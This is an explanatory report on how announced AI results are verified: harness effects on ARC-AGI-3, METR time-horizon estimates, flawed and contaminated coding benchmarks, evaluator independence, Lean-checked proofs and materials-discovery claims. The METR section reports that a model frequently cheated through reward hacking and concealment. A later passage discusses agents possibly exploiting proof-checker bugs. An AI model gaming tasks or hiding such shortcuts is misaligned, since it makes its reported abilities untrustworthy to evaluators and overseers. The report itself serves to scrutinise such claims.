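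The 7.8% was an accurate measurement of Sol in a minimal harness, but it was misleading as evidence of how well Sol can learn a new game, because the harness removed most of what Sol had worked out. OpenAI published no corresponding experiment for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so it is unknown how many of their reported reasoning errors came from the harness.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the hidden games with both kinds of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarises long histories, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every reasoning setting.

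| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

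The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score with the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. Because ARC Prize used the hidden games, OpenAI could not have tuned the adapter to each one, which removes much of the concern about custom harnesses.

ARC Prize's rule is to run each test once, so small differences within the table mean little. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, which may be chance. The adapter's six scores are all within about three points of each other. OpenAI's launch post used the highest, 99.9%. A draft that OpenAI had sent to reporters gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is the score at maximum effort.

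ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is more open-ended.

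Both answers are useful, but many people combined them in a comparison that answers neither question. After the launch, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an increase of 55 points instead of 92. The other 37 points come from changing the harness. Some outlets were more careful, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the lower figure first.

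The foundation's own summary table makes the same mistake easy. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, without harness labels. A frontier line drawn from that column rises from 7.8% in early July to 30.2% in late July and nearly 100% in September. Every point is an independent result, but the last part of the rise is partly due to a change of harness.

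A tracker also cannot correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-harness scores for three newer models. The table below compares them with the same models' scores using their providers' adapters. The adapter score listed for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's summary table and is presumably an adapter result, since it is so far above the standard score.

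| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The difference ranges from 16.5 to 47.7 points, and the order of the models changes too. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The standard harness has one clear advantage for a tracker because it still separates the models, while with adapters all four are within three points of the maximum.

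### Three time horizons for one model

ARC Prize's two scores came from two harnesses, whereas METR (2026) got three very different estimates from a single set of runs. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected cheating, meaning reward hacking or any other method the task had ruled out, more often than for any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent harness.

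METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated Sol's time horizon under two other rules.

| Treatment of runs classed as cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above 11.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.7 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 4.6 |

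The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. For example, 71 ÷ 11.3 is 6.3, and log₂ 6.3 is about 2.7. People usually describe METR's trend by the time the horizon takes to double, which estimates put at about four to seven months, depending on the years they cover. At four months per doubling, discarding the suspect runs moves Sol 11 months ahead on the trend, and counting them as successes moves it at least 18 months ahead. At seven months per doubling, the figures are 19 and 32 months.

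The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures come from the same evaluator and the same runs. A tracker that plotted only 11.3 hours would show no progress at the frontier, since METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by March, while one that plotted 270 hours would show the largest jump in the series.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, because someone who hires a programmer would not pay for a result that passes the tests without doing the job. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR adds that the prompts in its harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how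 often a model cheats.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own results and partly on the trend that a new measurement is supposed to test. A forecaster should therefore not count it as another independent data point.

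### METR's curve-fitting correction

The Sol evaluation came three months after METR had corrected an error in its curve fitting. The curve for each model gives its chance of success, p, on a task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human working time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR fits h and β to each model's results. Until March 2026, its software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat.

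Strong models succeed on most of METR's tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours, so their curves cross 50% near the edge of the data. A flatter curve crosses 50% further out, which gives these models a longer horizon. According to METR's analysis of the correction, removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of the trend.

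The same analysis shows how odd the results can be near the edge. The analyst changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed the horizon out.

Other reasonable choices also changed the results. Alternative curves reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. Using only the private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours, because the model did especially well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation, but ruling out training on them still depends partly on Anthropic's word.

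Estimates of how long people need for each task are also rough. METR calculates that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of three of the true value, and the errors probably make the longest tasks seem longer than they are. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

Most of these adjustments lower the horizons of the newest models and have less effect on older ones, so METR's published trend may be somewhat too steep, even though no company supplied any of its data points. The adjusted values mostly remain inside METR's published intervals, which are wide. People who chart only the central estimates leave those intervals out.

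### Errors in the tests

Better analysis cannot fix a benchmark score if the questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a clean version of an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 software problems and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

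OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was tests that required details the problem never mentioned. In one case the tests required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features beyond those in the problem. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three bugs.

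The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only problems that models tended to fail. It represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve any of these legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may have caused most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is worth about six points on the full benchmark. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that was not in the problem but appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, using up to 15 rounds of varied prompts. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact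 details of the problem text. The experiment shows contamination in all three models but does not measure how much it raised their scores.

Strict tests make a model look worse than it is, and contamination makes it look better. An outside evaluator such as Epoch AI, which runs this benchmark itself, would reproduce both errors because they come from the questions and the models, not the developer's procedure.

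OpenAI recommended that everyone switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software, AI agents and engineers checked the 731 public tasks. The agents' review, which a researcher supervised, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, the engineers found 34.1% broken, and OpenAI settled on about 30%. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% means that models passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more often than any other.

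OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks stay in use, and a company is more likely to investigate a test that scores its model too low than one that scores it too high. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it would have missed most tests that accept wrong answers. However, OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had created, and it published examples that anyone can inspect.

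Epoch AI replaced the first version of FrontierMath for a similar reason. Mathematicians had written and vetted every problem, but in May 2026 *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The share had risen to 42% by June, when Epoch AI repaired the benchmark.

One of FrontierMath's public sample problems had an error in its statement, which was corrected earlier. Epoch AI discovered that several models had correctly answered the question as written, but their answer did not match the key. After the later repairs, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on Backlist, which collects posts about AI. The old version was therefore an adequate guide to which model was better but a poor guide to how much of the mathematics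 any of them could do.

Faults like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 42% of a test's questions are unanswerable. A model that solves half of the rest scores 29%, and about three-fifths of its failures are on unanswerable questions. A better model that solves 90% of the rest scores only 52%, and nearly nine-tenths of its failures are on unanswerable questions.

### How independent the evaluators are

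METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. The agreement gave it access that outsiders normally lack, including the model's raw reasoning, a version without some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to questions about risk.

METR says that OpenAI's review was informally understood to cover only confidential information, and that it did not lead METR to change its conclusions or their tone. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it supports the arrangement as a step forward.

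There is no evidence that OpenAI used this power on the Sol post, which reports frequent cheating and concealment by OpenAI's own model. But readers can't detect posts that were never published. If a company can block unfavourable conclusions, the published evaluations may be more favourable on average than the full set, even if every published one is honest.

ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements with some of the companies it tests, and Chollet described "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models. Such contact can improve a test, as the Astra results show, but it gives the companies ARC Prize consults some influence over the harness. ARC Prize limited the effect of that influence by running the adapter itself and publishing the standard score beside it.

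The Astra evaluation also departed from ARC Prize's written rules. ARC Prize caps a run on its hidden set at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more, for a total of about $359,000 at the listed prices. ARC Prize did not explain the exception in its post, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A small company with an expensive system could reasonably ask why the cap applied to it.

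### What an outside test settles

An outside test is the best way to check whether a result is repeatable. ARC Prize's adapter runs, for example, confirmed on hidden games and with a newer model that OpenAI's settings make a very large difference. But when an outsider gets a different number, that is weak evidence about whether the developer's result is authentic, which still depends on the developer's records. Sol really did score 38.3% in OpenAI's harness and 7.8% in ARC Prize's, on different sets of games, and neither score is evidence against the other.

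Scores from one evaluator are comparable only if it used the same harness, test version and cheating rule for all of them. ARC Prize's column, METR's series before and after March 2026, and the two versions of FrontierMath each break one of these conditions, so a tracker needs to record all three with each score.

Rerunning a test doesn't show whether it measures what it is meant to. The evaluators who learned most about validity read the runs or checked the questions, as METR did with cheating and Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Developers can do this work as well as outsiders can, and OpenAI did it for ARC-AGI-3 and both coding benchmarks. A tracker that ignored everything developers publish would have avoided their inflated scores but also missed these corrections.

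## How have announced mathematical results been checked?

A benchmark score can change with the prompt, the harness or the hosting company, but whether a proof is complete doesn't depend on settings like these or on who reads it. Until 2025 it was hard to find qualified readers, since specialists could need months to check a long proof and everyone else had to take their word. By late 2026 many announced proofs came with a version in Lean, which anyone with a powerful enough computer could check in an afternoon. Readers can now be much surer that an announced theorem is true. But anyone who uses theorems as evidence of what AI can do also needs to know exactly what the system proved, how much people helped and how often it failed.

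### Claims that rested on experts' word

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, but it had found published papers that already solved them. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune reported. He had marked a problem as open if he personally did not know of a solution.

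Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that Weil deleted his post and that other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs. The search was still useful, because it found solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. A proof checker would not have caught Weil's mistake, which was about who had solved the problems, not whether the solutions were right.

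Three months earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported that a model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its model's proofs. Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the competition's coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. Only DeepMind's score was a verified result when it was announced. This difference mattered less than it would for a hidden test, because OpenAI published the proofs and any mathematician could mark them again.

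In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a harder exam, called First Proof. Its ten questions came from the organisers' own research, and they had found the answers but not published them. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key about a week later. OpenAI at first judged that six of its model's answers had a high chance of being correct. It withdrew its answer to problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, which left five. The organisers had not designed the round as a benchmark, and in their own trials beforehand the best public models answered only two of the ten questions correctly. OpenAI's staff had suggested that the model retry some approaches, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts, so five out of ten is a result for the model and its helpers together.

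In May 2026, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check its proof on the unit distance problem before announcing the result. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements like a square grid were essentially the best possible, but an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of better ones. The outside mathematicians also wrote a companion paper, which is 19 pages long according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Having experts read a proof is a sound way to verify it, but it takes time from a small number of people, and OpenAI released ten results on one day in August 2026 and 722 papers on one day in October.

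### What a proof checker establishes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this by hand, but the number of steps makes software necessary. With Lean, the check has five parts.

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to write the theorem in Lean's language. This is a separate task from proving it, and it can go wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed,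 although no valid proof of it can exist.

Lean breaks the author's proof down into elementary steps. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If a step doesn't follow, the proof fails to compile.

**Axioms.** Lean can list every assumption the finished theorem depends on. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms. If the author left a gap or used a result without proving it, that also appears in the list.

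An AI system that wrote thousands of lines of code could have redefined a word in the theorem, by accident or otherwise, making the theorem easier to prove. To rule this out, a reviewer writes the statement in a clean file that uses only Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library of mathematics. A tool called Comparator then checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement.

**Independent checkers.** The kernel is itself a program and may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that discoveries of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The remedy is to export the proof as an inert data file and run it through several checkers written by different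 people. Breitner wrote one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

If all five succeed, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This is stronger evidence than any rerun of a benchmark can give, because the check involves no chance and anyone who repeats it should get the same answer.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

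A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a bridge is a line whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. The cycle double cover conjecture says that in any graph without a bridge, one can choose loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. Several mathematicians proposed it independently about fifty years ago. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in July 2026, and OpenAI timed the announcement to the model's full public release.

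Mathematicians could check the proof quickly because it is two pages long. Carmesin outlines it in *The cycle double cover theorem*. Each line gets a nonzero label of three binary digits, so that the labels meeting at any point add to zero. An older theorem guarantees that such labels exist. The labels almost give the required loops, and adjusting them at every point leads to a system of linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

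The last step is to show that the equations always have a solution. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) argues by contradiction. If there were no solution, some of the equations would add up to 0 = 1. That would require an odd number of lines between two particular groups of points, but the way the labels add up at each point makes that number even.

Bloom assessed OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture within days and called it "very nice", while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* noted that other mathematicians had yet to check it fully. Jim Geelen and Sang-il Oum soon each wrote a complete version of the argument, and Oum's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) dates from the same month as the announcement. Krystal Guo formalised the core of the proof in Lean, and Carmesin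 and two colleagues wrote another Lean version, as did OpenAI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the release was 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

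The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had posted a running log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to the log, all 175,187 parts of the library had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. A checker called nanoda accepted the exported proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another called con-leche accepted it at 21:19, after a little over three minutes on 64. An older release of con-leche did not process the file because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof, and Sutherland recorded this as "not a rejection".

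Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the company whose model had helped write the proof. That is less of a concern because dozens of people compiled the library themselves and obtained the same export file, and third parties contributed checkers written in different programming languages.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before a proof existed. In Mathlib's version, every complex number s where the zeta function equals zero must have real part ½, excluding the negative even numbers and s = 1. Alpöge therefore could not choose a more convenient wording, and nobody had to argue about the statement.

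On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres reported that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. The 17-million-line Lean proof was much easier to certify, although nobody could yet explain the ideas in it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the Lean proof still lacked a full human exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof.

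### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching and bending but not if every change must also be smooth. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the release included a Lean proof that such a sphere exists, and by the next day a separate build report showed that the checker had accepted it.

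This settles the conjecture, since one exotic sphere is enough to disprove it. The papers prove more than the Lean code covers, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. They use two methods, and only the one based on objects called monopoles has a Lean proof. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026) joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this method may be "nonsense" without a Lean proof, and set up a public project to formalise it.

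OpenAI's files listed the review status of the Lean proof as "unchecked". Outsiders checked it, finishing at different times. By December 5, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) had inspected the formal statement but had not yet run the proof. Another build passed the proof that day, but a tracker that consulted only this audit would have called the result unchecked.

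### Does the formal statement match the problem?

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained everything needed to state it. Mathlib often lacks the definitions that other statements need. In the post on Xena, Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another open problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

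A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a tracker that treated "comes with Lean code" as "verified" would be wrong about roughly one theorem in eight. The papers without Lean code carry more risk, and OpenAI has already withdrawn three of them because of a sign error.

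The unit distance problem has several formal proofs, which do not all establish the same result. OpenAI's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs for some fixed δ above zero. A package on Reservoir, which indexes Lean code, formalises a simpler argument by Alpöge that refutes the conjecture without proving that bound, as noted in the package's documentation. A list with one line per problem could describe both as "unit distance conjecture disproved, checked in Lean".

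Some formal proofs also assume earlier theorems without proving them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line version of OpenAI's unit distance proof that assumes two results from older papers. Its makers compared the wording of these results with the originals by hand. Another team's version, of roughly 33,000 lines, assumes the same two. If either result were wrong, both versions would fail, so they are less independent than two separate proofs would be. Assuming well-established theorems is reasonable as long as the claim is always reported with its list of assumptions.

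A correct formal proof may be little evidence that the written proof is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can "blow up", so that the calculated speed becomes infinite, and said that Lean had certified the proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check does not verify the paper's argument. The theorem's wording also matters. Hales lists the formalised result as "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. A claimed proof for a fluid without such a force was still incomplete in November.

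### How much people contributed

For the cycle double cover conjecture, people chose the problem and wrote one long prompt, which OpenAI published. The prompt told the model to assume that a complete proof existed and not to answer that the problem was still open. It had up to 64 agents work in parallel, with some trying to refute each candidate proof. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours before giving up, but the model finished in under one hour. Most of the prompt is elicitation, and it contains no mathematical ideas for the proof.

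Bloom said the proof's main ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and complained that OpenAI's paper did not cite it. Bloom thought the proof could have been found in the 1980s. Sutherland told Scientific American that people may not try an easy problem because it has a reputation for difficulty. On this view, the proof is strong evidence that AI can persist and read widely, but weaker evidence that it can invent new theory.

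Alpöge, an expert, produced the Riemann proof through months of repeated work with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he began the search in an easier setting and then moved it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. This is his own account, and Lean cannot confirm it because it checks only the finished proof, not how much of it Claude contributed.

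Benjamin Friedman points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that all 722 papers in OpenAI's October release list "OpenAI" as the author, which leaves out the mathematicians who produced them. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over credit. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem, and that OpenAI denied this.

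### The attempts that failed

Bloom told readers of the cycle double cover proof that companies try many open problems at once and report "only" the successes. Choosing the best of 27 variants on Arena is the same kind of selection, but luck can't make a false theorem pass a proof checker. Reporting only successes does hide the success rate, so learning that a model solved nine hard problems is much less informative if we don't know whether it tried ten or a thousand.

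Reported costs can also leave out failed attempts. According to *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026), Google DeepMind's system solved nine Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per solution. OpenAI reports an average of three hours of model time per result in its October release. Suppose Larch tries 300 open problems at $400 each and solves nine. It can truthfully say that each successful run cost $400, but it spent $120,000 in total, or about $13,300 per solved problem. Anyone planning to use the system on a new problem needs the larger figure.

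Anthropic has published one failure of this kind. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes asking a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician examined the result, and a Lean version passed Comparator. Three months later Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. The two attempts suggest that expert guidance made a difference, but they don't show how much, because the model may also have improved in between.

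### How public lists classify AI's part

Lean's developers run a Lean leaderboard that uses Comparator to decide whether a submission counts. Most of its problems already have known solutions, so an entry is evidence that a system can write a formal proof. Unlike with lists of open problems, there is usually no need to establish who solved a problem first.

Bloom's site records whether each Erdős problem is open or solved and marks solutions that have a Lean proof. The mathematician Terence Tao helps maintain a wiki, attached to the site's data, that separately records what AI contributed. In early 2026 the wiki sorted contributions by what the AI had done and by whether the solution was full or partial. The same categories work for the cases above, though most of them are not Erdős problems.

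| What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|
| Found an existing solution in the literature | GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems, October 2025 |
| Wrote a formal version of a known proof | Lean versions of the unit distance proof |
| Solved the problem after people supplied a prompt | Cycle double cover conjecture |
| Solved the problem together with an expert | Riemann hypothesis |

The wiki also has a category for problems that an AI solved on its own but that had already been solved in a paper nobody involved knew about. Such a solution is still evidence of ability, though the paper may have been in the model's training data. Tao warns on the page against using it as a scoreboard, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty, people rarely report failures, and some problems are "open" only because nobody has searched the literature thoroughly. Entries can change category when an earlier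 solution turns up, so the number of problems listed as first solved by AI can fall.

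## What became of announced advances in science, medicine and engineering?

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks within a day of its release. No program can similarly confirm that a crystal exists, a chip layout works or a diagnosis is right. Someone has to make the powder, rebuild the software or follow the patients, which can take months or years. Of the five prominent cases below, only AlphaChip has critics who dispute the measurements as a whole. In the others, the reported figures changed little, and most of the problems were in how they were described and compared.

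### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

On November 29, 2023, Google DeepMind published a post titled "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning". *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system behind it, GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict how stable a crystal would be. In each round, software proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and the networks discard those they predict are unstable. Density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, then tests the rest, and its results become training data for the next round.

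A crystal counts as stable if no other crystal, or mixture of crystals, made from the same atoms has a lower energy. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable crystals form the lower boundary, called the convex hull. A new crystal that falls below the existing hull becomes part of it, but a later discovery may remove that crystal from the hull.

In slides from October 2024, Aykol (2024), a member of the GNoME team, gives 2.2 million crystals as stable "with respect to Materials Project", an existing public database, and more than 400,000 as new stable materials. The headline used the larger number. If ten new crystals share a composition and all lie below the old hull, all ten count towards the larger number, but only the one with the lowest energy can count towards the smaller.

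Neither number counts things that people have made. Merchant and colleagues report that other scientists had made 736 of the stable crystals, about 0.2% of them, independently of GNoME. This is good evidence that the method finds real compounds, but not that it led anyone to a new one.

Nobody could test the whole list by experiment. The A-Lab, a robot laboratory announced on the same day, attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, and at that pace 400,000 would take about 320 years. Attempting a random sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share that can be made, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

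Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reviewed the predictions as chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also argued that the word "materials" should be reserved for compounds with some demonstrated function. They still thought the method was promising.

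Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper's claims, and Aykol's slides from six months after the critique kept both numbers. The two sides disagree little about the calculations. The figure of 2.2 million is sound as a count of crystals that lie below the old hull, but the evidence never supported it as a count of discovered materials.

### The A-Lab's novel compounds

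The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, automates the synthesis of new materials, a step that GNoME leaves out. Software plans a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the product and suggests a new recipe if the first one failed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets (71%).

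To identify a product, the A-Lab shines X-rays on the powder. Crystals in the powder scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software then adjusts a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the fit is poor, or if another crystal would fit equally well, the identification is unreliable.

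Within six weeks, chemists at Princeton and University College London posted a critique that examined each reported product. In the journal version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials. They argue that automated refinement is not yet reliable and that the predictions did not account for disorder.

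A calculation may predict a crystal in which iron atoms occupy one set of positions and magnesium atoms another, but in a real furnace the two metals may spread at random over both sets. The resulting powder has the right ingredients in the right proportions, but this disordered version may be a compound that chemists have known for decades. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can differ in only a few weak peaks, which an automated fit can easily miss. Leeman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

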